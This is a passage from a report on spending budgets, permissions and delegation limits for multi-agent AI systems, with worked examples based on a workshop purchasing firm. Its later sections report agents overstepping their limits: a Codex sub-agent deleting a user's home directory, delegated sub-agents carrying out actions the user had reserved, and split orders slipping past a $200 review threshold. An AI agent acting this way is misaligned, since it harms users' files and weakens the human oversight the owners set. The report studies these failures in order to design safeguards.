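Yang and Shi also built a stronger single agent, which planned and reviewed every step and had the same token limit as the team. The table compares success rates for the same three combinations. The figures in brackets show typical token use as a multiple of the basic agent's.

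| Company and model | Basic single agent | Single agent that plans and reviews | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% (5.4×) | 12.0% (5.8×) |
| Telecoms, GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 27.3% (4.9×) | 19.3% (2.8×) |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% (4.9×) | 45.3% (2.9×) |

The planning agent beat the team in two of the three and tied in the third. But it used about five times as many tokens as the basic agent without detectably improving on it, which supports the view that extra computation is often wasted.

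The team was seriously handicapped, however, because its orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools. The database agent carried out only about 25 per cent of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. When the researchers let the orchestrator see the descriptions in a small trial, the share rose to 72 per cent, but they did not repeat the full experiment. The planning agent could see the descriptions, so its advantage comes partly from better information. Customer service is also hard to divide among agents, because customers reveal what they need a little at a time.

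These results cast doubt on a rule of thumb from Kim and colleagues, who found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks. In two of Yang and Shi's combinations, the single agent was clearly below that level, and the team still did worse. That is a reason not to increase a budget just because a single agent performs poorly, though two cases from one flawed design can't refute the rule.

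### Other ways to spend the same money

A single model can also use extra computation without launching sub-agents, for example by answering a question several times and taking the most common answer. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with teams that software had designed automatically. The teams consistently did worse, even though they cost up to ten times as much. Yang and Shi mention one exception, a set of maths questions. Teams designed by experts did better than the automatically designed ones on one dataset and were also more cost-efficient, so the finding doesn't apply to every team.

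Whether the budget is set in model calls or tokens matters in these comparisons too. Yao's single agent did better overall when the number of model calls was equal, but one design with sub-agents solved a wider range of medium-difficulty problems while using fewer tokens. An owner who pays by the token might therefore prefer sub-agents for part of the work.

### What a tighter limit costs

A small budget can still be worse than a large one. In two of their combinations, Yang and Shi also limited the basic single agent to the 75th percentile of its normal use, and its success rate fell by 4.0 points in one and 6.7 in the other. The same limit lowered the team's success rate more. Quadrupling the team's balance raised its success rate by about 9 and 15 points, but it remained well below the single agent's.

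Ye and Tan's code-review experiment found a much larger saving. One agent wrote a Python program, and a second agent ran it against tests and either approved it or asked for changes. The pair attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with limits and once with almost none. The limits cut average token use by 90 per cent, from 34,606 per problem to 3,461. The pair solved 52.9 per cent of the problems with the limits, compared with 60.0 per cent without them. If the limits had no effect on the solve rate, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time (p = 0.13).

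The limits may reduce the number of problems solved. Agents solved 37 of the 70 problems with the limits and 42 without them, and a real loss of that size can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a sample of 70. A rough 95 per cent interval, worked back from the p-value, runs from a loss of 16 percentage points to a gain of 2, so an owner who cares about solving problems should take the possible loss seriously.

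The experiment also changed several things at once. The agents with limits had a cap of 50,000 tokens and up to three rounds of revision, and their prompts showed how much they had used. The other agents had no token cap, up to six rounds and no information about a budget.

The token cap probably had very little effect, because the average run used only about 7 per cent of it. The number of model calls halved, from 9.0 to 4.5 per problem, but average token use per call also fell by about 80 per cent, so fewer calls explain only part of the reduction in tokens. The budget information may have made the agents briefer, or the limit on rounds may have prevented a few very long runs. Either measure could work just as well with new grants, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a fixed total.

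If removing the limits really did produce the five extra solutions, each one took about 436,000 additional tokens. The 70 runs without limits used about 2.2 million more tokens in total. With limits, the agents used about 6,500 tokens per solved problem. A firm that needs one particular program to work might still find the extra tokens worthwhile.

Ye and Tan found a clearer loss when they restricted reasoning on 50 logic puzzles:

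| Mode | Reasoning effort | Time limit | Puzzles solved | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

More reasoning went with more correct answers, but the time limit could explain the whole difference between urgent and balanced mode. If a run that times out counts as a failure, timeouts account for 13 of the 15 failures in urgent mode and 5 of the 7 in balanced mode. The difference is itself uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.05. It does illustrate how a limit can hurt, because an agent that stops just before it has an answer has used nearly all the money and produced nothing.

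Limits can also help an agent finish its task. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, agents wrote messages for 24 urgent crises. One agent without limits kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the version with limits completed the task.

### Allowances that agents don't use

A larger allowance helps only if the agent uses it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a web-research agent on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The agent had equal limits on searches and page visits, which the researchers varied together. It couldn't see how much of its allowance was left.

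| Allowance for each tool | Balance visible | Average searches | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the allowance from 30 to 100 led to less than half an extra search per question. The agent tended to stop when it judged its answer good enough or got stuck, unaware that most of its allowance remained. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but it's hard to see how so few extra searches could cause that, and results from repeated runs varied by about 1.2 points.

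Liu and colleagues added a short report of the agent's balance after each tool result, with some initial advice on how to search when the balance is high or low. With an allowance of 10, the informed agent did about as well as the uninformed agent with 100, and cost 31 per cent less. When both agents had an allowance of 100, the reports raised accuracy from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 1.0 and 1.8 points on the same questions.

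These are small gains on very hard questions, and all three models date from 2025. The tests also used one agent at a time. Still, they suggest that sub-agents may not use larger new grants if they don't know how much of their budget is left. Status reports would be less useful in a shared pool, where other agents can use up the remaining budget.

### Dividing the same money better

How well a fixed total works also depends on how the agents divide it. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's method, ZEBRA, is for jobs with a known series of phases, such as planning, writing and revising a program. Before the job starts, a language model estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach about half of its potential quality, and how many to reach about 90 per cent. It also estimates the most that the phase could contribute. The software turns these estimates into a curve for each phase:

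f(x) = a × (1 − e^(−bx))

Here x is the money spent on the phase, a is the most the phase can contribute, and b sets how quickly its contribution approaches a. Each further dollar helps less than the one before. The software looks for the division at which one more dollar would add the same amount in every phase that receives money. At any other division, moving some money from a phase where it adds less to one where it adds more would improve the result.

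Suppose a report has two phases. Planning can contribute up to 20 points of quality and revising up to 80, and every dollar spent on a phase closes half of the gap that remains. With p dollars for planning and r dollars for revising, the total quality is

20 × (1 − 2^(−p)) + 80 × (1 − 2^(−r))

Dividing $4 equally gives the planning and revising phases $2 each, which yields 15 points from planning and 60 from revising. At that split, extra money would add about 3.5 points per dollar in planning and about 13.9 in revising. Moving $1 from planning to revising brings both rates to about 6.9. Planning then yields 10 points and revising 70, so the total rises from 75 to 80 with the same $4.

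The gain from a good division is largest when money is short:

| Total | Best division (planning, revising) | Quality | Quality with equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0, $2 | 60 | 50 |
| $4 | $1, $3 | 80 | 75 |
| $6 | $2, $4 | 90 | 87.5 |
| $8 | $3, $5 | 95 | 93.75 |

With only $2, the best allocation spends nothing on planning, because the formula adds the two contributions together. If a report without a plan were worthless, the formula would have to multiply them instead. ZEBRA also has a version in which one weak phase lowers the whole result.

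Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested both versions of ZEBRA on 150 programming tasks with four phases. A tight total made the work worse, but the score fell by a smaller percentage than the budget. With half the normal budget, the chain version kept 94.4 per cent of the normal score, compared with 88.1 per cent when a language model chose the shares directly. Equal division scored about 5 to 6 points below the chain version. With 80 per cent of the normal budget, the better version kept 98.1 per cent of the score.

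ZEBRA with half the normal budget also beat equal division with 80 per cent of it. This matters to the case for new grants because dividing the budget better helped more than increasing it by 60 per cent.

On a second kind of task, answering questions from several pieces of evidence, ZEBRA did no better than equal division. The three phases contributed about equally, and ZEBRA gave them 31, 39 and 30 per cent of the budget. So equal division doesn't always hurt an owner who has no idea which parts matter most.

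At the 50 per cent budget level, the model call that produces the estimates cost about a third as much as the budget itself, and the main results don't count this cost toward the limit. With it included, ZEBRA still beat a model's direct choice of shares at the 80 per cent level, but its advantage at the 50 per cent level on the question-answering tasks was no longer statistically significant. The jobs tested were very cheap, at about a cent per programming task, and the cost of the call would matter less for a job that costs several dollars.

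Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also kept only tasks whose cost was fairly stable from run to run, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for an orchestrator with an unfamiliar job. Even so, the phases left about 20 per cent of the budget unspent under ZEBRA, and about 30 per cent when a model chose the shares directly. Supporters of a shared pool can cite this as a measured case of money held where it wasn't needed. But a variant that redivided the money partway through the job did not improve the results, so freeing unspent money may help less than they expect.

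An owner who often runs the same kind of job may not need ZEBRA. Dividing the budget in proportion to what each phase spent in earlier, unlimited runs scored only about one point below the chain version. This method needs no estimate from a model, but it requires paying for those earlier runs first.

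## Can a total hold when agents run in parallel, fail or finish late?

A fixed total protects the owner only if the software can enforce it while the agents work. This is hard when several agents run at once, because the software can record a model call's token use only after the call returns.

### Steps already under way

Docker's software checks its limits between turns, so a run can exceed them by whatever the turn in progress uses. In Docker's sample message, a run with a $0.0300 limit stops after using $0.0312. Docker advises owners to leave a little headroom, but doesn't discuss sub-agents whose turns overlap.

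Agents running in parallel can each have a step under way when the money runs out. Suppose the workshop's 21 agents share the $500 pool and no step costs more than $4. The software checks the balance before each step and subtracts the cost afterwards. If the agents have spent $499 and all 21 start a step at once, every check passes because $1 is left. If each step costs the full $4, total spending reaches $583. With only one cent left, the excess would be almost $84. In general, n agents whose steps cost at most s dollars each can exceed the limit by almost n × s dollars.

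A divided budget has the same problem. If each of the 21 agents has its own share and goes over by one step, the excess can again reach about $84. In practice, the excess would probably be smaller under either arrangement, because the purchasing agent and its buyers are waiting for the agents below them much of the time.

An owner can plan for an excess of this size by having the software block new steps once spending reaches $416, which leaves $84 for the steps in progress. Shorter model responses or fewer parallel agents would reduce the margin needed.

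Leaving headroom doesn't work for purchases. If each step can be a $100 order, the excess can reach about $2,100, more than four times the whole $500 budget. A limit on purchases is reliable only if the software subtracts the price from the balance before the agent places the order, and refuses the order if the balance is too low. The software can do this because an agent normally knows the price in advance. If all 21 agents try to place a $100 order from a full $500 pool, five orders go through and the software refuses the other 16.

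### Several agents reading one balance

Even if the pool is charged first, two agents can overspend it by checking the balance at the same moment. Suppose $100 is left, and the snack buyer and the cable buyer each want to place a $70 order. The software handling the snack order reads a balance of $100, but before it subtracts the $70, the software handling the cable order also reads $100. Both orders go ahead, and the agents spend $140. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which operation finishes first.

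This is the typical fault behind the 11 fan-out cases in Khan's catalogue. Khan reproduced it with three sub-agents running at the same time on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the unprotected version, the sub-agents shared a balance of 60 (all amounts here are in thousandths of a cent). Each one checked that the balance could cover an estimated cost of 31, made its model call and only then recorded the actual cost of 23. While one sub-agent waited for the model, the others checked the same balance, so all three went ahead and together spent 69.

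Khan compared this with three protected designs and tested one of them at two limits. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Design | Limit | Sub-agents that made a call | Average spending | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock, in Python | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 |
| Shared counter with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
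| Divided budget, in Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided budget, in Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 |

(The locked Rust counter spent so little because Khan tested it with a much shorter prompt.)

The 30 overshoots amount to one demonstration repeated 30 times, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same output each time, and three calls at 23 each will always exceed 60. When Khan varied the limit, the unprotected version overshot only if the total for the three calls was above the limit. A developer who tested it with a limit of 100 would have seen nothing wrong, and the fault might have appeared only later, when prompts got longer or more sub-agents ran.

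A lock prevents the race by making the other agents wait while one checks the balance and reserves its money. The first sub-agent reserves 31, which leaves 29. That is too little for the next one's reservation, so it doesn't make the call. When a call finishes, the software replaces the reserved estimate with the actual cost and returns the difference to the pool.

Khan's divided version relies on the Rust language's rule that a value can have only one owner. When a parent passes a budget to a sub-agent, ownership moves with it, and the compiler rejects any later line in which the parent uses that budget. Splitting a budget uses up the original and produces two smaller ones that add up to the same amount. The compiler rejected all three of Khan's attempts to write the faulty program: giving one budget to two sub-agents, copying a budget, and using the parent's budget after splitting it.

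A properly locked counter also stops two agents from relying on the same money. But a Python program that lacks the lock may seem to work for months, whereas the Rust compiler rejects the faulty program before it can run. Few projects can take advantage of this, because by Khan's estimate seven or eight in ten of the catalogued incidents come from Python projects, which would need a rewrite. The compiler's protection also covers only budgets inside one running program, so it couldn't stop the printing company's computer from spending money that the workshop firm's computer had already used.

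The race is therefore a reason to build a shared pool carefully, not to replace it with a divided budget. At a limit of 60, the locked pool allowed one sub-agent to work. The divided budget gave each sub-agent 20, less than a call was estimated to use, so none did any work.

### What cautious estimates leave idle

Reserving a cautious estimate before each call can leave money unspent. In the locked Python test, one sub-agent spent 23 and the remaining 37 went unused, although two calls would have cost only 46. The other two sub-agents were blocked because they checked the budget while the first one's reservation of 31 was still in force. If they had tried again after it finished, one of them could have gone ahead.

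The same thing happened when Khan connected the software to Rig, a framework for building agents in Rust. An agent had 40 small tasks and a limit of 5 cents. It completed 22 of them for 4.04 cents, and the software refused the other 18. A task cost about 0.18 cents on average, but the software reserved 5.64 times that amount, or slightly more than 1 cent. The remaining 0.96 cents couldn't cover another reservation, although it would have paid for about five more tasks.

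In a second Rig test, four sub-agents shared a pool of 5 cents and stayed within it, spending 4 cents in total. They made 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls, because the software handled requests in the order they arrived. This was one small run with one model provider, but it shows that a lock can protect the total without dividing it fairly among the agents.

Parallel work ties up more money because the agents all hold reservations at the same time. If the workshop's 21 agents each have a $4 step under way and the software reserves five times the cost, it holds $420 of the $500 for steps that will cost $84. The owner of a prepaid account may need to keep a larger deposit as a result. In Khan's example, a firm that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of 50 cents would set aside $3,000 a day for $500 of actual use.

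An estimate that adjusts to earlier calls brings the typical reservation down to about twice the actual cost. Costs are harder to predict for models that reason at length before answering, because their hidden reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost for these models, and recommends first using the provider's own limit on reasoning.

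After a call finishes, the software still depends on the provider to report the call's cost correctly. If a user cancels a response halfway, for example, the final usage figure may never arrive. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only half of the real cost, and 666 went over the limit. When the provider reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by 138 per cent on average. Comparing the ledger with the real bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23 per cent. Khan chose these errors to test the software, so they don't measure how often providers get usage wrong, though the catalogue includes reports of missing or incorrect figures.

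### A payment that completes after its refund

A purchase usually has a known price, so the software can reserve the right amount. But the agent may not find out whether the purchase went through. Zhu and Wang show how this can break a total even when every agent started with a correct share:

1. An owner allows two payments, and the orchestrator assigns one to sub-agent A and one to sub-agent B.
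2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost on the way back.
4. After waiting for a set time, the orchestrator's software assumes that A has failed and takes back its unused payment.
5. B receives that payment and makes it.
6. A's original request, which had only been slow, now goes through.

The agents have made three payments with permission for two. The conservation rule held at every step, because the agents' shares never added up to more than two. It still failed to protect the owner, because it applied only to the shares, and A's payment was already out of the software's control.

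Waiting longer before the refund makes this less likely but can't rule it out. When the time runs out, the software can't distinguish a request that never arrived from one that arrived but whose reply is late, and the refund is safe only if the request never arrived.

Many payment systems give each order a unique number to prevent double charges, but that doesn't solve the problem either. If A sends the same request twice, the shop can recognise the number and charge only once. But B's extra payment is a different order with a different number, so the shop has no reason to refuse it.

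The firm could try to cancel the extra purchase afterwards. Zhu and Wang argue that a cancellation can fail or cost money, and that the agents have still exceeded what the owner allowed. This may not matter much for a box of name badges, but it matters more when the payment can't be reversed or when the limit applies to something like changes to a live system.

### Keeping an uncertain payment charged

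Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money charged until someone proves what happened. In their example, A's payment would still count against the budget after the reply went missing, so B would have nothing left to spend. A's late payment would then be the second of the two that the owner allowed.

Their ledger puts every dollar in one of six places:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = total granted

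Money is in transit while one agent passes it to another, and reserved while an agent prepares an order. Just before the order leaves, the software moves its price to "uncertain". (Zhu and Wang's word is "quarantined".)

Suppose the workshop's agents have spent $180 and the handouts buyer sends its $160 order to the printer, but no confirmation arrives. The ledger shows $180 spent, $160 uncertain and $160 available. If the software instead refunded the order after an hour, it would show $320 available. If the other agents spent all of that and the printer then charged the $160, the total would be $660.

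The $160 can leave the uncertain category in three ways. If the printer sends an authenticated receipt, the software records the actual charge and returns any difference. If the printer proves that it never accepted the order and never will, the software returns the whole $160. If the printer never gives a clear answer, the firm can keep waiting or write the money off. A write-off makes the $160 permanently unavailable, even if the printer later confirms a lower charge.

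To prove that an old order won't go ahead, the printer has to block it so that a delayed copy can't get through. The printer also has to confirm that it hadn't accepted the order before the block, because a block doesn't cancel work in progress.

The software must also record the charge before it sends the order. If it crashes between the two steps, the firm has $160 tied up for an order that was never sent. If it sent the order first, a crash could leave the firm with an order that its ledger doesn't show. Zhu and Wang accept some idle money to avoid unrecorded orders.

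An agent that finishes normally can return what it didn't use. If an agent disappears, the owner can recover only the money that isn't needed to cover orders that might still be charged, and may then have to finish the job with less.

### A sub-agent with two parents

So far every sub-agent has had one parent, but a sub-agent can have more than one. Suppose the snack buyer and the handouts buyer both use the same courier agent to arrange delivery. The purchasing agent has set aside $50 for delivery, and both buyers' records refer to that same $50. If the courier agent adds the two figures, it appears to have $100.

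Zhu and Wang avoid this by treating each unit of the budget as if it had a serial number. The workshop's dollars would be numbered from 1 to 500, with dollars 451 to 500 set aside for delivery. Both buyers offer the courier agent those same dollars, so the software detects the overlap and doesn't combine the offers. If the snack buyer instead offers dollars 201 to 220 and the handouts buyer offers 301 to 330, the offers don't overlap, and the courier agent can have all $50. The software can store ranges instead of individual numbers.

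The software must also take the money from both buyers in the same operation that gives it to the courier agent. Otherwise, a crash halfway through could leave a buyer and the courier agent with the same dollars. Both amounts must come from the same original grant, and neither may include money for an unresolved order. It is simpler to keep the two amounts separate and charge each delivery to one of them.

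On this approach, a sub-agent that works for two parents has only the money that someone transfers to it, so having two parents doesn't entitle it to two budgets. A shared pool avoids the question of ownership, since the courier agent would draw on the common balance. But if each buyer has its own limit within the pool, the firm still has to decide whose limit a delivery counts toward.

### What the guarantee depends on

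Zhu and Wang prove that their rules keep spending within the total, but only under demanding assumptions. Every purchase must pass through a gateway that checks the ledger, so an agent that knows the company's card number could bypass the system. Stored records must survive crashes. The gateway must also prevent the final charge from exceeding the reserved amount, so the guarantee fails if the printer can add $15 for delivery to a $160 order after accepting it.

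The full guarantee also depends on the seller, which must recognise order numbers, answer queries about old orders and be able to block them. If the seller only issues receipts, the ledger can avoid unsafe refunds, but money for an unconfirmed order may stay locked up permanently. If the only evidence of payment is the agent's own statement, the ledger may add up and still not match what happened. Many ordinary shops probably don't meet the full standard, so a firm may have to choose between leaving money idle and accepting some risk of overspending.

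The proof also concerns an abstract set of rules. The guarantee would apply to a real system only if its developers showed that each part of their software follows those rules, and Zhu and Wang have not done this for a production system.

Zhu and Wang's tests were small. Software checked all 16,592 states that a model with two agents and two units of budget could reach, and found no overspending. A separate model, with four units and 21 states, covered splitting and combining budgets and was the only test of a sub-agent with two parents. When they removed the checks for outdated and overlapping claims, this second model produced eight claims on four units. They removed both checks together, so the result doesn't show what either one contributes.

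They then ran two programs with separate databases, one to keep the budget and one to accept payments. Across ten scenarios they killed a program nine times, at moments such as after a payment had gone through but before the reply. A separate checker found no violations, though it did find overspending in a version that refunded payments after a timeout. No language model or real seller took part, and scripted events stood in for the agents' decisions. The tests give some confidence that the rules handle these failures, but they don't measure how often payments complete late or how much money would get stuck in a real business.

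### When the connection breaks

Another of Zhu and Wang's results doesn't depend on how well anybody writes the software. Suppose one $100 payment is left in a shared pool, and the snack buyer and the cable buyer run on different computers. The connection between the computers fails, but both buyers can still reach the shops. The firm might want two things:

- Either buyer can spend the last $100 without waiting for the connection to return.
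- The two buyers never spend it twice.

No system can guarantee both. If only one buyer, of either snacks or cables, wants to make a purchase, that buyer's computer has to approve it using what it knew before the connection failed. If both buyers want to make a purchase, neither computer can tell that the other has received a request, so each is in the same position as if its buyer were the only one. Both computers approve, and the buyers spend $200.

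More reliable computers don't help, because the argument already assumes that neither computer crashes or loses data. Letting each computer decide at random doesn't help either, because if each might approve a purchase on its own, there is some chance that both will.

The firm can avoid the problem by assigning the $100 to one buyer before the connection fails. That buyer can then spend it safely, and the other has to wait. Divided budgets have an advantage over a pool here, because a buyer that is cut off can keep spending its own share and the total still holds. With a pool, a buyer that can't reach the balance has to stop if the firm wants to be sure of the limit.

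A divided budget is less flexible while the agents are disconnected, though. If the badge buyer has $47 to spare and the handouts buyer needs it, the money can't move until they reconnect. If the connection fails in the middle of a transfer, the money stays in transit, and neither can spend it until a single record shows that the recipient accepted the transfer or the sender cancelled it.

How much a lost connection matters depends on where the agents run and what they buy. Agents that run inside one program and share a counter, as in a Docker session, usually have no connection to lose. Model costs are also less of a problem if the provider keeps the balance, as Anthropic does for sessions on its servers, because an agent that can't reach the provider can't make model calls. The risk is greater when agents on different computers pay outside sellers, so assigning money in advance is most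 useful there.

The workshop firm could combine the two arrangements by giving each of the five buyers $60 and keeping the other $200 in a central pool. The badges, cables and stationery each cost $50 or less, so those buyers could finish even if they lost contact with the pool. The handouts buyer would need another $100, so if it lost contact, it would have to wait until it could reach the pool again.

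## Does a spending limit also limit what the agents can do?

Agents can stay within their budget and still do things that nobody approved. Suppose the firm gives its purchasing agent $1,000 to furnish the workshop room, and a person has to approve any purchase above $200. The room needs 30 folding chairs at $30 each. No shop has 30 in stock, so the agent launches 5 sub-agents and asks each one to buy 6 chairs. Nobody reviews the $900 order because it has been split into five purchases of $180.

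None of these agents is trying to avoid review. The purchasing agent splits the order because of the stock, and each sub-agent correctly applies the $200 rule to its own purchase. Dividing or pooling the budget makes no difference, because the agents spend $900 of an approved $1,000.

One agent could do the same thing by placing five orders in a row, but splitting the task makes this more likely, because each sub-agent has information about only its own 6 chairs. If n sub-agents place one order each, they can spend up to n × $200 without review, so five can spend the firm's whole $1,000.

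### What a rule for the whole task would have to count

The firm could apply the $200 threshold to the total unreviewed spending of all agents in the tree. The second chair order would bring that total to $360, so a person would review the purchase when the firm had bought 6 chairs rather than 30. But this rule would also interrupt ordinary shopping. If the agents spend $40 on badges, $50 on cables, $40 on stationery and $80 on snacks, the total is $210, and a person has to review four small, unrelated purchases.

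Counting by purpose avoids this. When the purchasing agent decides to buy 30 chairs, the software could give that decision a reference number and require every sub-agent to attach it to its orders. The threshold would then apply to the total for each number. Sub-agents must not be able to create new numbers. The total also has to include orders still in progress, because otherwise all five sub-agents could pass the check at the same moment. The purchasing agent also has to state the whole purchase before splitting it. If it launches one sub-agent for seating and another for spare chairs, the software would count two purposes and apply the threshold to each separately.

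The firm could also count orders instead of dollars. With a limit of two unreviewed orders, the third chair purchase would need approval whatever its price. Zhu and Wang allow for such budgets, which can count effects on the outside world, units of risk, and disclosures to a particular recipient, as well as money and paid calls. The firm can divide or pool these budgets like money.

*Bounded Agents* combines a check on single actions with running totals. Its software scores each action's impact, based on how irreversible the action is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data are. An action that scores above a threshold needs a single-use approval, valid only for that exact action. Because the software scores every action separately, five modest purchases can each stay below the threshold. Cumulative ceilings for the session are meant to catch actions that add up in this way.

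However, a new session starts with a clean record. In one of the paper's tests, an agent read data in one session and sent it out in another, and the software allowed both steps. A firm could have the same problem if its agents bought some of the chairs on Monday and the rest in a new session on Tuesday.

### What a sub-agent can reach by default

Some harmful actions cost almost nothing, so a spending limit does little to prevent them. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory.

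An OpenAI employee responsible for Codex gave three conditions for the fault, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのCodexに不具合、ホームディレクトリを削除する恐れ* (2026). Codex had to be running with full access and without a sandbox, a barrier that confines a program to certain files. The model then had to try to reuse the setting that points to the home directory, and delete the directory by mistake. A limit on dollars or tool calls would hardly have helped, because a deletion like this takes one command. A sandbox restricted to the project folder would have protected the user's other files.

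The sandbox limits the agent's scope, and many sub-agents start with a wide scope. Anthropic lets a developer list the tools a sub-agent may use, but a sub-agent without a list gets every tool available to sub-agents. A code reviewer that should never edit files can have just three tools, for reading and searching them. If the developer leaves a tool off the list, the sub-agent works without it and gets no permission prompt or error. Even if the developer hasn't defined any sub-agents, Claude can launch a built-in general-purpose one unless the developer turns this off.

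Credentials can be harder to restrict. In OpenClaw, each agent can have its own login profiles, but the software also adds, as fallbacks, the profiles that all agents share. An agent's own profile takes priority when the two conflict, but no setting isolates an agent from the shared profiles. If the workshop firm gave the handouts buyer its own account with the printer, the buyer could still use the shared logins. OpenClaw is stricter about the owner's private memory, which a sub-agent that runs as a different agent gets only if the owner launched it from a direct chat.

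An orchestrator could choose a suitable scope for each sub-agent, but current models do this poorly. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tested twelve models as orchestrators in 41 scenarios. No model scored above 50 per cent on precision, the share of granted file access that the sub-agents needed.

Training can improve this. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on examples built from written procedures, which specify the tools and files that each step requires. On the same benchmark, precision rose from 35.4 to 59.5 per cent for files and from 59.9 to 73.3 per cent for tools. The model also completed 56.6 per cent of the tasks, up from 45.0 per cent, possibly because the examples also taught it how to do tasks. Tighter permissions therefore don't have to make the work worse. Training on an existing collection of tool-use examples, by contrast, lowered precision for files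 from 35.4 to 24.1 per cent.

### Narrowing the scope at each step

In *Bounded Agents*, the software rather than the orchestrator sets each sub-agent's scope. It allows only what falls within both the parent's scope and the scope of the sub-agent's role. The table applies this rule to three of the workshop's agents.

| Agent | Its role allows | It receives |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Search shops, place orders, read the attendee list, send email | All four |
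| Name-badge buyer | Search shops, place orders, read the attendee list, edit design files | Search shops, place orders, read the attendee list |
| Supplier checker | Search shops, send email | Search shops |

A sub-agent inherits every ban on its parent, in addition to the bans that come with its own role. The badge buyer can't edit design files because its parent can't. The supplier checker can't send email because the badge buyer can't, even though the purchasing agent can.

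Without such software, a user's restrictions can get lost when agents hand over work in their own words. Xu and colleagues tested this on 600 simulated office tasks in which the user reserved some actions. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also had a tool that could fax it. A single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 11.7 per cent when supervisors delegated the work to other agents. With delegation, the rate rose from 2.7 per cent at one level to 19.8 per cent at three.

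The number of agents doesn't explain the increase, because networks of up to eight agents working as equals stayed below 1 per cent. More than seven in ten of the restrictions that disappeared did so at the first handover, when the lead agent restated the task. But the deeper trees also involved more handovers and more opportunities to call tools, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth. The supervised teams also completed 97.1 per cent of tasks, compared with about 86 per cent for the other designs.

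A tight budget could make the problem worse, because an owner can save money by having an expensive model lead cheaper sub-agents. Xu and colleagues tested this arrangement with GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano. Under supervision, these mixed teams carried out reserved actions in 24.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 1.0 per cent when every agent used Sol. Sol lost restrictions about as often in both cases, but the Sol sub-agents rarely then took the reserved action.

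The researchers then tried two remedies. In the first, each agent narrowed the permissions it passed on. This stopped every reserved action, but it also blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the calls the tasks required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points, because the delegating agents couldn't predict what the others would need. In the second, separate software checked every call against the user's original request. It blocked at most 3.5 per cent of required calls and changed completion by at most 4.5 points, but some reserved actions still got through. In the main runs, the test automatically approved every request for confirmation, so a careful person might have stopped more of the reserved actions.

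These results are evidence against letting agents do the narrowing. They are weaker evidence against the overlap rule, because under that rule software applies roles that someone has already defined. A badly defined role could still block necessary work, so the firm would benefit from testing the roles on ordinary jobs first.

### A narrow permission is not a balance

Narrowing limits what each child can do, but not what the children can do in total. Zhu and Wang point out that two agents can hold the same narrow permission even when only one of them may use what remains. If the firm has approved only one more order, the snack buyer and the cable buyer could each place an order and still be within their scope.

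*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a protocol that limits tools and spending separately. Each agent carries a signed token that lists its permitted tools, a dollar ceiling and an expiry time. When an agent delegates, it adds a signed block for the next agent, and this block can only narrow the permissions. In one example, a person's system issues a token for search and email with a ceiling of $5. The orchestrator then passes on search alone, with a ceiling of $1. The software confirms that search was on the original list and that $1 is no more than $5.

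The check doesn't subtract a token's $1 limit from the $5 grant. The orchestrator could pass on ten such tokens, and each would pass the check, even though together they would allow $10 of spending. Zhu and Wang describe the ceiling this way, and Prakash confirms that the figures are limits for each token, "not running balances".

Even a single token doesn't enforce its own limit. The check at each call covers the ceiling written in the token but not what the agent has spent so far. If each search cost 3 cents, a sub-agent with a $1 token would pass its ceiling on the 34th search, and nothing in the token would stop it. The agent can choose to add a record of its costs when it finishes, but by default nobody else verifies it. Prakash leaves limiting total spending to the software that runs the agents.

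This design lets a shop's computer verify a token in less than a millisecond without contacting the issuer, because the permissions in the token don't change. To check a balance, which changes with every payment, the shop would need an up-to-date record of what all the other agents had spent. In tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which included forged tokens, expired tokens and calls to tools outside the agent's scope. The tests covered six kinds of attack, but none combined several valid tokens to overspend.

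An owner can combine a token, which shows that an agent is allowed to place orders, with a ledger, which shows whether any orders are left in the budget.

### Six ceilings for one session

Such a ledger could also track quantities other than money. *Bounded Agents* proposes six ceilings, which the software sets at the start of a session and the agents can't change. One limits the "blast radius", a measure of how much harm an action could do. The table gives examples for the workshop.

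| Ceiling | Example | What the owner has to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Two layers below the purchasing agent | A number |
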